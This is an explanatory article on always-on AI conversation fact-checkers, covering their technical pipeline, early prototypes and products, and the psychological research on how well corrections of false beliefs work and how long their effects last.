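# What research on correcting false beliefs implies for always-on AI fact-checking of conversation

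## What is an always-on AI fact-checker of conversation?

An always-on AI fact-checker of conversation is software that listens to people talk and, without being asked, picks out their factual claims, checks each one against outside evidence and alerts someone when a claim looks false. It can run on a phone, a watch, a pair of glasses or a laptop. It combines speech recognition, web search and a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

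Each alert is a correction, a message that a claim someone has just encountered is false. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on corrections for decades, and their results are the best available guide to how such a system would affect people's beliefs. The guide is imperfect because the experimenters usually chose which claims to correct and knew the truth about each one, whereas an AI that listens all day has to find the claims itself and will sometimes be wrong about them.

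An always-on fact-checker is appealing because spoken claims go by quickly and few people interrupt a friend to look something up. In *Feeling the Facts*, Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 university staff and students before testing a fact-checking watch on them. Most knew how to check a claim (90% used search engines), but they reported checking casual conversation least, and online articles and television news most. Lack of time was the main obstacle, followed by forgetting. These are self-reports from a small and mostly young group, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The interviews also complicate the case for the device, because participants could imagine wearing it in business meetings, debates and sales pitches, but some thought it impolite in personal conversation, where they check least.

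### How one sentence passes through the system

Gupta and colleagues illustrate their watch, Fact-Nudger, with an exchange in which one person tells another not to worry about a nut allergy, because chocolate bars do not contain nuts. The listener's watch vibrates and displays a message that many chocolate bars do contain nuts, or traces of them. The system goes through six steps between the remark and the vibration.

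**Speech to text.** A speech recognition model turns the sound into words, which it does very well on clean recordings and less well on real talk. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) cites a word error rate of about 2.5% for OpenAI's Whisper model on audiobook readings, and about 18% for a collection of podcasts. The podcast figure dates from 2020 and newer models should beat it, but the kind of error matters as much as the rate. If the recogniser drops the word "not" from the chocolate remark, a dangerous claim becomes a harmless one and the watch gives no alert. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for spoken claims about traffic law and allergies. In live sessions, it transcribed speech from a camera microphone as "drink white driving". Such errors caused more trouble than the model that reached the verdicts.

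**Speaker attribution.** The system then works out who spoke, a task engineers call diarization. This hardly matters for the chocolate remark, which stands on its own, but it matters a great deal when the same information comes in its more usual form, as a question and answer: "Any nuts in this?" "No, none." Neither line is a checkable claim by itself. Chun and colleagues point out that claims in conversation often build up over several turns and speakers, so software that swaps the speakers or clips a turn can miss the claim. Some designs, such as ClaimGate, skip diarization and cut the transcript into passages, ending each one after a pause of 3.5 seconds or at 35 words.

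**Picking out checkable claims.** Most talk contains nothing to check. "Don't worry" is reassurance, and only the part about chocolate bars can be true or false. This distinction is hard for software to make. Forcha and colleagues trained an early filter using only traffic-stop chatter as examples of speech to ignore, and it flagged 77% of the passages in the transcript of an unrelated laboratory meeting. That figure fell to 8.7% after they added 1,400 examples of off-topic and everyday talk and a check that the rulebook contained something relevant. The improved filter still flagged 112 of 117 test claims, but the researchers wrote those claims themselves, which probably made the result look better. When trained on traffic law, the filter flagged only 57% of the allergy claims.

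A customer of Even Realities, which makes smart glasses, described a failure at this step in a comment on the company's website. When the customer's wife mentioned that their son wanted to be a dinosaur for Halloween, the glasses displayed a fact-check explaining that humans cannot physically turn into dinosaurs.

**Retrieving evidence.** The system next searches for evidence to check the claim against. MIT Media Lab's *Feeling-the-Facts* project page describes a working version of Fact-Nudger that searches the web. ClaimGate instead searches a closed library, which contains 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas statutes (plus summaries of court rulings) for traffic stops and 280 passages of official US health information for allergies. A closed library is easier to trust but doesn't cover most everyday conversation. Retrieval is useful either way. When Forcha and colleagues made their language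 model rely on memory alone, it judged true claims false or false claims true in 20 of 141 legal cases, compared with five when it had the retrieved rules.

**Reaching a verdict.** In ClaimGate, the language model restates the claim as a plain rule, selects one retrieved passage, quotes the deciding words and marks the claim and passage as the same, different or unrelated. Ordinary code turns that mark into "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". For the chocolate remark, the model would restate the claim as "chocolate bars contain no nuts" and select a passage stating that many do, so the verdict would be "contradicted". "Not covered" means only that the evidence does not settle the matter.

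Whether the remark is false depends on what the speaker meant. It is false about chocolate bars in general, but it may be true if the speaker was pointing at one particular bar, and audio doesn't capture what is on the wrapper. The surrounding conversation helps somewhat. Chun and colleagues report that a text-only model scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, when it had only the 15 seconds before each claim, and 0.71 when it had the whole dialogue, including later talk that a live checker would not yet have.

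The last step is deciding whether to interrupt. The working Fact-Nudger can wait for more speech, ignore the claim, or vibrate. Its builders reserve vibration for claims that credible evidence contradicts and that carry real consequences for the listener, such as claims about health or money. The system chose the right option in 40 of 50 awkward cases they put together, which included jokes, unfinished sentences and speakers who correct themselves. It responded on average about 3.5 seconds after the speaker stopped, which is soon enough to keep someone from eating the chocolate, though the conversation may already have moved on.

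A mistake at any step affects the later ones, so researchers have begun to score each step. The benchmark *TRILOGUE* (2026) separately scores claim selection, retrieval and verdicts in spoken dialogue, then substitutes clean transcripts to measure how much speech recognition errors reduce performance.

### Three choices that separate designs

Designers must first decide whether the system listens all the time or waits for a question. Some tools already check claims on request. The fact-checking site Snopes has FactBot, which answers questions on any topic, and users of the social network X can ask its chatbot Grok whether a post is true. These tools help only people who have time to ask and remember to do so, and the survey participants ranked lack of time and forgetting as their two biggest barriers to checking anything. An always-on fact-checker removes that burden, but its microphone has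 to stay on, and it needs a filter to predict which claims deserve checking. Many designs fall in between, with the user switching the system on for one meeting or debate. Several of Fact-Nudger's participants asked for such a switch.

Another choice is who gets the alert. *Factually* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the Fact-Nudger work, describes a watch or ring that vibrates for its wearer alone, and sketches three scenes. In the first, two sisters discuss their grandmother's medicine, and one wrongly says that it lowers blood pressure. In the second, friends bet a lunch on whether Taylor Swift speaks Mandarin. In the third, a parent helping with homework tells a child that dinosaurs lived alongside humans. The parent is wearing the device, so here the alert corrects the wearer's own mistake in private. When somebody else has made the mistake, a private alert leaves the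 speaker uncorrected unless the wearer says something. A shared screen or a voice in the room would give everyone the correction at once, but it would also correct the speaker publicly.

The remaining choice is whether to give a verdict or prompt people to check for themselves. Gupta and colleagues say that Fact-Nudger favours cues that encourage people to verify over hard verdicts, but the text on the watch in their example begins with the word "False", so the two can overlap in practice. Researchers have tested them separately, though. In correction experiments, they tell people that a claim is wrong, while in experiments on "accuracy prompts" they only remind people to think about whether what they see is true. Evidence about one may therefore not apply to the other.

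### What exists in late 2026

Research prototypes exist but are at an early stage. Factually sends its transcript to language models and web resources and offers more detail in a phone app. Its evaluation was a demonstration to ten potential users, who liked it and asked for more informative vibrations and control over its sensitivity by topic. The 2026 experiment used a simulated version of Fact-Nudger that sent scripted alerts while people watched videos, and MIT Media Lab plans a trial of the working system in unscripted conversation. ClaimGate runs on a desktop computer. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated an earphone assistant that listens continuously and whispers one to three words unasked, but it gives reminders and social guidance and does not check facts.

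Several small developers sell continuous checking, or say they do. The fullest description is on Faktum's *Know what's true while they're still talking* page, which presents a €14.99-a-month iPhone app that listens in the background in 26 languages and shows the user a verdict, a citation and a suggested counterargument. The page still has a "Get notified at launch" button, and its testimonials are based on "beta testing scenarios". A launch notice on hunted.space's *Faktum* page also lists a Mac version and 20 free minutes a month. In the notice, the developer says that audio never goes to a cloud service, which contradicts the product page's description of transcription on secure servers.

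The others are smaller still. Nick Myer's *The Informant* offers automatic checking that tells speakers apart, starting at $6.99 a month, and Myer's *Fact Fast* is a $4.99 app for debates and other live speech, according to their App Store listings. The browser extension *Truth* takes rolling snippets of 30 to 120 seconds from Zoom, Google Meet, Teams or YouTube and puts labels such as true, false, opinion or scam on the page. The Chrome Web Store's *FactCheck AI* listing describes another extension, which covers live video and audio. AppGoblin's *Actually* (2026) page lists an Android app released in May 2026. Hardly anyone seems to use these products. The Chrome store counts 18 users for Truth, and The Informant and Fact Fast have one rating each. Everything known about how the products work comes from their makers, and Faktum gives no figure for the accuracy of its verdicts, even when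 answering that question directly.

Devices that listen all day for other purposes are easier to find. *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about* (Forristal, 2026) describes four (Bee, Friend, Limitless and Omi) that produce notes, reminders, transcripts or companionship, and none that checks facts. Even Realities' support site lists explanations, background on people and suggested answers among the functions of its conversation feature, but not fact-checking. Since devices with microphones are already on sale, adding a fact-checker to one would mostly be a matter of software.

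### The terms

Research on corrections and research on detection systems each have their own vocabulary, and judging an always-on fact-checker takes both.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A message saying that a claim someone has met is false, with or without an explanation | The watch shows "False: many chocolate bars contain nuts" |
| Truth discernment | The gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones | A listener who rates true claims 5 out of 7 and false ones 3 has a gap of 2 |
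| False positive | A true claim that the system flags as false | The watch buzzes at "peanuts are legumes" |
| False negative | A false claim that the system leaves unflagged | The watch stays still at the chocolate remark |
| Sensitivity | The share of false claims that the system flags | It flags three of four false claims: 75% |
| Specificity | The share of true claims that the system leaves alone | It leaves nine of ten true claims alone: 90% |
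| Base rate | The share of checked claims that are in fact false | Two of 20 checked claims are false: 10% |

Researchers measure discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, as well as belief in false claims, because a listener who grows suspicious of everything will also believe fewer falsehoods. For a similar reason, sensitivity (the share of false claims flagged) and specificity (the share of true claims left unflagged) need separate figures. In the Fact-Nudger study, Gupta and colleagues planted errors in the alerts. For a video with four true claims and four false ones, a single false alarm gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 75%, and a single miss gives the reverse. Overall accuracy is 87.5% in both cases, so a buyer cannot use it alone to judge whether the device raises false alarms or misses false claims. Making half the claims false is also a laboratory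 convenience, and people chatting with friends presumably say false things much less often.

### Evidence from the page, predictions about talk

Most research on correcting false beliefs has used writing: headlines, social media posts and short news reports that participants read and then rate. Work on automated checking has also focused mostly on writing, according to the review of earlier studies in *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (2026). Gupta and colleagues criticize existing interventions because most require a person to stop and look at a screen, and so miss word of mouth. Their own experiment is about as close as anyone has come to testing how an always-on fact-checker affects people's beliefs, but its participants watched short videos on a laptop rather than talking to anyone.

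A listener cannot reread speech the way a reader can reread a headline. Chun and colleagues stress that tone and pacing affect how credible a speaker sounds, even when the words are identical. In conversation, the person who made the mistake, perhaps a friend or a boss, is also usually present during the correction. Any of these differences might make a correction stronger or weaker than the headline studies suggest, and for most of them we can still only guess which.

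## Do corrections change what people believe?

In most experiments, people believe a false claim less after they read a correction, but they still believe it more than people who never saw the claim. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. How far belief falls is much less settled. Published average effects range from almost nothing to very large, mostly because researchers have averaged different things. Someone selling a fact-checking watch could therefore cite a published figure to support almost any claim about how well it works.

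### The standard experiment

Researchers usually test a correction by comparing people who saw it with people who didn't. Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) did this with 10,600 people in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*. Each participant went through three rounds, each about a different false claim. One claim used in France was that vaccinated people are more contagious than unvaccinated people. In each round, participants were randomly assigned to see nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by a fact-check from a professional organisation. The misinformation was shown in its original form where possible, such as a viral video. Everyone then rated the claim's accuracy from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

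The people who see nothing form the control group, and their ratings show how many would believe the claim anyway. Comparing the groups yields two quantities. Suppose that researchers ran the same test on the remark that chocolate bars contain no nuts, with belief rated from 0 to 100, and got these invented averages:

| Group | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Saw nothing | 20 |
| Heard the remark | 60 |
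| Heard the remark, then read a correction | 35 |

The remark raised belief by 40 points, from 20 in the control group to 60 among people who heard only the remark. Among people who also read the correction, belief was 35. The correction effect is therefore 25 points (60 minus 35), and the remainder is 15 points (35 minus 20). A researcher could fairly report either that the correction worked or that it did not fully undo the remark's effect.

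Psychologists call this remainder the continued influence effect, a term that also covers any other influence a false claim has on people's reasoning after a correction. Some psychologists instead follow a single group and ask for a rating before the claim, after it, and after the correction. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) defines both quantities for both designs, using the same subtraction in each.

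Researchers combine experiments that use different rating scales by dividing each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The result is called d. If the standard deviation in the chocolate example were 25 points, the correction effect would be d = 1.0 and the remainder d = 0.6. A correction effect of d = 0.39 means that the average corrected person believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of uncorrected people do. Other researchers report a correlation, r, which for small effects is about half of d.

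The chocolate example assumes that few people believed the claim beforehand, which is often untrue of well-known falsehoods. In the ten-country experiment, 51% of the control group already agreed that the Gates Foundation stood to make enormous profits from COVID-19 vaccines, and 36% agreed that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA. Seeing the misinformation made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points on the four-point scale, while corrections made them more accurate by 0.16. Corrected people therefore ended up slightly better informed than people who had seen nothing, because the correction also weakened beliefs they already held. As a result, the comparison with the control group showed no lingering effect of the misinformation. Conversations include both well-known myths and claims that nobody present has heard before, and the same correction may affect belief in them quite differently.

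### How far belief falls

The largest estimates come from *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people in all. Presenting misinformation increased belief in it by d = 2.41 to 3.08, and corrections reduced that belief by d = 1.14 to 1.33. Both effects are very large by the standards of psychology. Even after correction, the misinformation had an effect on belief of d = 0.75 to 1.06.

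*How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) offers a likely reason why these numbers are so high. Across 65 results, corrections had a moderate average effect (r = .35), but the effect was much larger for misinformation that researchers had made up for the experiment (r = .48, or a d of about 1.1) than for real-world misinformation (r = .14, or a d of about 0.28). People have no stake in a made-up story and have heard it only once, so they give it up easily.

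Fact-checks of politicians and political claims do about as well as the real-world figure would suggest. Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, combined 30 results from 20,963 people and found an average effect of d = 0.29. The effect was weaker when fact-checkers used graded "truth scales" instead of a plain verdict, when they refuted only part of a claim, and when the claim came from an election campaign. People's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge weakened it considerably further. In a passage that appears in Chan and Albarracín's reply, Walter and colleagues add that the effects become negligible as study designs get closer to how people encounter fact-checks in real life. Laboratory results may therefore not carry over to fact-checking on a wristwatch.

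Porter and Wood (2021) found more encouraging results in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, which tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, using the same three groups as the later vaccine study. The false claims included that salt water kills COVID-19 and that the planet is cooling (GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics, *Is there something WEIRD about fact-checking?*). Fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects lasted more than two weeks. Exposure to the misinformation had raised belief by less than 0.07 points.

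A five-point scale has four steps between its ends, so 0.59 points is about 15% of the distance from complete disbelief to complete belief. The ten-country figure of 0.16 on a four-point scale is about 5%. Porter and Wood worked on both studies and used much the same method, so the threefold difference presumably reflects the claims, the countries and what people believed at the start, and no single number describes the effect of corrections in general.

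Estimates of how much influence misinformation keeps after a correction vary even more. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that the average remaining effect was tiny (r = –.05) and only just statistically significant. Chan, Jones and colleagues had estimated it to be several times larger. Some effect usually seems to remain, but its size is uncertain.

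### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of corrections to false claims about science, including vaccines and climate change. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were "on average, not successful". The average effect was d = 0.19, and it fell to d = 0.11 after they fixed mistakes in their coding. The newer figure is based on 75 studies and 245 effect sizes, and its 95% confidence interval, –0.04 to 0.26, includes zero.

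Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this null result came from combining two different measures. Chan and Albarracín had entered each correction effect as a positive number and each remainder as a negative number, then averaged them. In the chocolate example, the average of +25 and –15 is +5. If the correction had removed exactly half of the belief that the remark created, the average would have been zero, even though belief had dropped.

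*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the research-criticism blog Data Colada, criticised an average that combined how much corrections reduced false belief with how much false belief remained. Simmons compared this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five pounds they had hoped to lose but didn't, and concluding that the diet had no effect. When Simmons analysed the two kinds of result separately, corrections reduced belief by d = 0.48, and misinformation persisted by d = 0.39. The combined average was slightly positive largely because the dataset contained more results of the first kind. Simmons advised against citing either the 0.48 or the 0.39, because the studies differ so much from one another and some may be flawed.

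Chan and Albarracín defended the pooling in their reply. They had defined "debunking" as the balance between the correction's effect and the misinformation's persistence, so a result of zero meant "as much correction as misinformation persistence". Only 28% of the experiments measured both effects, while 45% measured only the correction and 27% only the persistence, and pooling let them use all the experiments. They wanted as many effect sizes as possible because their registered aim was to learn which conditions make corrections stronger or weaker. They also argued that the purpose of meta-analysis is to combine unlike measures.

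Chan and Albarracín's most interesting argument concerns publication bias. A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its precision, and a lopsided plot suggests that some results were never published. The plot of correction effects had too few weak and negative results, as it would if failed corrections had gone unpublished. The plot of remainders had too few studies in which little misinformation survived. When Chan and Albarracín combined the two datasets, the plot became more symmetrical, which they took as a sign that the pooled measure was sounder. The gap among the correction effects is a good reason to suspect that published correction effects are too high. The case for pooling is weaker, because two datasets with gaps on opposite sides will look balanced when combined, whether or not the missing studies exist.

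The reply gives the correction effect on its own as d = 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), which happens to match Simmons's figure for the remainder. It is lower than Simmons's 0.48 because the two analyses make different assumptions about results from the same study. So both sides accept that corrections reduce belief in false claims about science. Chan and Albarracín wrote that they "never suggested that corrections had no effect", but that its small size is still a problem when so much misinformation survives.

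The sides also disagree about whether other researchers were misled. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers, or 35%, that used the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections do little or nothing. Chan and Albarracín reviewed the same papers and agreed about only six. They excluded several because, they said, the writers were referring to the pooled effect. One of the excluded papers, by Vendeville in 2023, cites the meta-analysis for the statement that debunking is "rarely effective at best". A reader would take from that sentence a belief that the correction effect of d = 0.39 contradicts, which was Butler and colleagues' complaint.

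The published averages are easier to compare with the question written next to each:

| Source | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | d = 1.14 to 1.33 | How far does belief fall after a correction, mostly in the laboratory? |
| Chan, Jones and colleagues | d = 0.75 to 1.06 | How much belief survives the correction? |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | r = –.05 | Does any influence survive the correction? |
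| Walter and Murphy | r = .14 | How far does belief fall when the misinformation comes from real life? |
| Walter and colleagues | d = 0.29 | How far do fact-checks shift political beliefs? |
| Porter and Wood | 0.59 of 5 points or more | How far do professional fact-checks lower belief in four countries? |
| Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis, after coding fixes | d = 0.11 | For science claims, is the fall in belief bigger than the remainder? |
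| Chan and Albarracín | d = 0.39 | How far does belief in false science claims fall? |

How much a correction reduces belief is the right measure for deciding whether a fact-checking watch should alert its wearer, because the wearer has already heard the claim. The belief that remains after a correction matters for deciding whether to rely on alerts at all or to try to stop false claims earlier.

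### What makes a correction work better

Corrections work better when they include an explanation. Psychologists distinguish a retraction, which only states that a claim is wrong, from a refutation, which also explains why or gives the correct account. In a review of earlier work, *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) reports that refutations work better than retractions, and that long refutations appear to work better than one-sentence ones. Van der Linden and colleagues likewise put a detailed reason at the top of their list of what makes debunking effective. However, Chan, Jones and colleagues found that detailed corrections were associated with larger drops in belief and, to their surprise, with more false belief remaining afterward. These are comparisons between studies, so the detailed corrections may have targeted more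 elaborate and convincing falsehoods.

The usual explanation for why detail helps is that people build a mental model of an event, an account of what caused what. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025) describes how people will keep a complete but wrong account if the alternative has a gap in it. Suppose a colleague says the office is cold because the company didn't pay its heating bill. An alert that reads "False: the bill was paid" leaves the listener with no other explanation for the cold, while "False: the boiler broke on Monday" provides one. Walter and Murphy's results fit this explanation, since corrections that appealed to coherence had the strongest effect of any they list (r = .55).

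Corrections tend to work less well on political topics. Walter and Murphy found weaker effects for political misinformation (r = .15) than for health misinformation (r = .27), and Chan and Albarracín's 2023 analysis also found that corrections worked better on topics that aren't politically divisive. In the ten-country study, the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines changed their beliefs least after a correction. However, Van der Linden and colleagues call the comparison between health and politics mixed, and a health claim can become political, as vaccines did. This is less of a problem in much everyday talk, because few people's identities depend on questions like whether Taylor Swift speaks Mandarin, one of the disputes that the designers of the Factually watch imagined.

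What happens before a correction arrives also affects how well it works. Chan, Jones and colleagues found that corrections worked less well, and misinformation persisted more, when people had come up with their own reasons to support it. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were weaker when people had encountered the claim several times, had heard it from a credible source, or had gone some time without a correction. Conversation can create nearly all of these conditions. Friends agree, add supporting stories and repeat the claim, and listeners usually have some reason to trust them. An alert within seconds would at least shorten the delay.

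Format, by contrast, seems to matter little. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared corrections that state the myth first, corrections that state the fact first, and corrections that give only the fact. In theory, stating the fact last leaves it fresh in memory, stating it first sets the frame, and leaving out the myth avoids making it more familiar. In the first of four experiments, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science and then a correction in one of these formats. Their scores for accurate beliefs about climate, on a scale from 1 to 5, were statistically indistinguishable, at 3.54 for myth-first, 3.64 for fact-first and 3.50 for fact-only. On one question, though, people who read the myth first estimated that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming,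 against 89% and 88% in the other groups (the correction gave the figure as 97%). The researchers caution that a single question may be unreliable, and they conclude from all four experiments that the order makes no considerable difference as long as the correction includes the key ingredients.

Van der Linden and colleagues extend the point to tone and placement. In the research they cite, rude, neutral and affirming corrections worked equally well, as did corrections in different places on a social media page. However, *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (2025) later found that corrections showing both the false headline and the true one reduced belief most durably, mainly because people were better at recognising later that they had seen a correction. This is a reason for the watch to restate the false claim in its alert. An alert that says only "False: many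 chocolate bars contain nuts" works only if the wearer can tell which remark it is about.

### When the correction is one short comment

Most of the corrections in these experiments were too long to fit on a watch face. The closest match is *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025), a test of short comments under Facebook posts with 3,000 people recruited in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in March 2021. Each person saw nine real posts about COVID-19, six of them false. One group saw short comments from other users debunking four of the false posts. Another group saw the same comments with a preview of a fact-check from a news organisation such as the BBC, including its headline. The control group saw no comments. Participants rated how accurate each claim was on a four-point scale and how likely they would be to share the post.

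The comments reduced belief only slightly. Comments without a fact-check lowered accuracy ratings by 0.01 points in the United Kingdom and by 0.08 in Brazil and in India, and none of these drops was statistically significant. Comments with a fact-check lowered ratings by 0.07 points in the United Kingdom, 0.10 in Brazil and 0.16 in India, and only the drop in India was significant. The drops in belief ranged from 1% to 11% of the control group's ratings. Willingness to share fell by similarly small amounts. Comments with a fact-check were not significantly more effective than comments without one.

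The effect was weak partly because British participants hardly believed the posts to begin with, so corrections had little to change. The published percentages imply that those who saw no correction rated the false claims at roughly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 means "not very accurate". Altay and colleagues also note that participants couldn't click on the fact-checks, and that longer corrections might have worked better. Still, the Indian figure of 0.16 matches the average for full professional fact-checks in the ten-country study, so short corrections can do about as well as long ones, though in this experiment they mostly didn't.

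### What to expect from a buzz and one line of text

Any forecast for conversation has to rely on these experiments with text and video. For a falsehood that the wearer has heard many times, the closest figures come from studies of real-world misinformation and short comments. They suggest that a correction would lower belief by 0 to 15 points on a 100-point scale, probably towards the bottom of that range. Corrections look more promising for claims that are new to the wearer. When a friend says something wrong about a medicine or a train time, the wearer may have had no earlier opinion about it, much like participants reading the invented stories for which Walter and Murphy found r = .48. Nobody knows what share of the false claims in ordinary talk are new to the listener, and the device's average benefit depends heavily on that share.

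The real effect could be smaller than either forecast because people may pay less attention to corrections during a conversation. In the ten-country study, people assigned a video could not skip ahead, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that people don't encounter fact-checks this way in daily life. Someone listening to a friend can ignore a buzz or read only half the correction, whereas the short comments on Facebook stayed on the page below the post.

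On the other hand, the watch could reach people whom fact-checks usually don't. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that fact-checks often miss the people who believe the falsehood, partly because those people avoid them. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that getting corrections to the right people may matter more than improving their format. The watch would deliver a correction every time it caught a false claim, to someone who had just heard it. But the speaker may be the only person in the room who believes the claim, and a private alert doesn't reach the speaker. Like the British participants, a listener who already had doubts has little belief for a correction to reduce.

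The one-line correction should give the right fact and, if there is room, the reason, because a bare "False" is the weakest kind of correction. Putting the explanation behind a tap, as Factually does with its phone app, keeps the line short, but Altay and colleagues' results suggest that just including a source is unlikely to persuade people who don't open it.

Changing a belief may also fail to change what people do. In the ten-country study, corrections made beliefs about vaccines more accurate but had no detectable effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated, although the experiment could have missed a modest one. A decision about vaccination depends on many things besides one false claim about DNA. For the person with the nut allergy, though, a single fact settles whether to eat the chocolate, and a little doubt may be enough to make them read the wrapper.

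## How long does a correction last, and when should it arrive?

Most of the effects described so far come from ratings people gave within minutes of reading a correction, but listeners often need the information later. Someone who hears that a grandmother's medicine lowers blood pressure may not act on it until her next doctor's visit, when much of the correction's effect has probably faded. Researchers who retested the same people after two weeks typically found that a third to two-fifths of the initial effect remained, and sometimes found no detectable effect.

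### How fast the effect fades

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments that surveyed the same people more than once, with 6,983 participants in all. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*, participants first read real claims, some true and some false, about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley, along with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They rated the claims immediately and again two weeks later. The fact-checks changed beliefs at once, but most of the change had disappeared after two weeks.

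Earlier experiments seemed more encouraging. In Porter and Wood's four-country tests, for example, most effects lasted more than two weeks. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports that among people whom Porter and Wood contacted again, 11 of 17 fact-checks still had a detectable effect, and about 40% of the initial effect remained. The paper gives a similar figure, 39% after two weeks, for the ten-country vaccine experiments by Porter and colleagues. It also cites a study of COVID-19 claims in the United States and Great Britain in which the effects did not last.

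Coppock and colleagues ran eight panels during the 2020 US election campaign, with 17,629 people. Participants rated false claims on a scale from 0 (certain that the claim is false) to 100 (certain that it is true), and full PolitiFact articles lowered belief by 10.5 points on average. After a week, 48.9% of that effect remained. After more than two weeks, 34.3% remained, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The published article had wrongly reported 66% and 50%. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* traces the wrong figures to an earlier analysis that nobody had updated, and also finds a copying mistake in the code for the later survey. Only one of the six corrections followed for more than two weeks still had a detectable effect, which had barely weakened. It concerned a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation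 of children from their families.

These results are closer than they sound. An effect that has shrunk to 35% or 40% of its original size has "largely faded", but it may still be "detectable" if it started large enough and enough people took part. Porter and Wood found an initial average drop of at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and 40% of that is about 0.24 points. The vaccine corrections had an initial effect of 0.16 points on a four-point scale, of which about 0.06 remained. In Coppock and colleagues' data, the plausible range for the surviving share runs from below zero to 76%, so the data are compatible with both complete fading and the 40% that others found.

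The amount of detail in a correction may explain some of the remaining differences. Fazio, Hong and Pillai (2023), in *Combatting rumors around the French election*, tested real fact-checking articles of about 250 words on rumours such as one that Emmanuel Macron wore an earpiece in a televised debate. Among American readers, belief fell from 4.2 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 immediately after reading, and the effect was still present a week later in both American and French samples. It was much larger for the Americans, who knew little about the election and had no side in it. Length cannot explain all the differences, though, because Coppock and colleagues also used full articles and found that the effect halved in a week.

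Another likely reason is that people meet the same falsehood again between surveys. Coppock and colleagues chose claims that were circulating at the time, on average 13 days after the claims first appeared online, so participants may well have come across them again. *One Dose Is Not Enough* (Craig and Vijaykumar, 2023) tested the effect of seeing a falsehood again after a correction, with 468 British adults. Participants rated ten false statements about COVID-19, including one that garlic cures it, then saw World Health Organization graphics debunking all ten. They then read ten messages in the style of WhatsApp forwards, five supporting the false statements and five correcting them again. The graphics had made people more sceptical of the statements. That benefit shrank when a message supported the falsehood but held when a message repeated the correction. The experiment took place in a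 single session, so it shows that new misinformation can undo part of a correction within minutes, but it doesn't show how often this happens in daily life.

Friends and relatives probably return to their favourite claims often in conversation. An always-on fact-checker has an advantage over an article here, because it could repeat the correction each time a claim came up.

### Why people drift back to the false claim

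One explanation is the concurrent storage hypothesis, which holds that people keep both the claim and its correction in memory, and that the correction fades over time. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (Grady, Ditto and Loftus, 2021) describes a related idea called the sleeper effect, in which people stop connecting a message with the reason for doubting it. Two weeks after the conversation, the listener may remember that the medicine had something to do with blood pressure but forget that the watch buzzed.

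The experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* fit this explanation. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues showed Americans false headlines on unfamiliar topics, such as one that Virginia receives more federal money than any other state (the right answer was California), and then corrected them. They tested 351 people again after a week and 369 others after a month. Belief in the corrected headlines rose over both periods, though it stayed below belief in uncorrected false headlines.

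How far belief rose again varied with whether people remembered the correction. When participants were certain, both immediately and later, that they had seen a correction, their belief stayed well below where it had started. When they were certain at first but not later, their belief after a month was statistically indistinguishable from their rating before any correction. These are correlations, and a correction people found convincing may also be easier to remember. Participants also became worse at telling which headlines the researchers had corrected. After a month they were more likely than on the first day to be certain they had seen a correction where there had been none.

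Chae and colleagues favour a different explanation. Their laboratory's summary, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), suggests that people don't necessarily forget the truth, but it is no longer "top of mind" when they need it. They tested this by correcting two misleading claims, that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris supported defunding the police. They then sent a randomly chosen group reminders to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without repeating the full fact-check. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the corrections weakened after about five to seven days, but people who received these "accuracy reminders" were more likely to hold on to them for up to two weeks.

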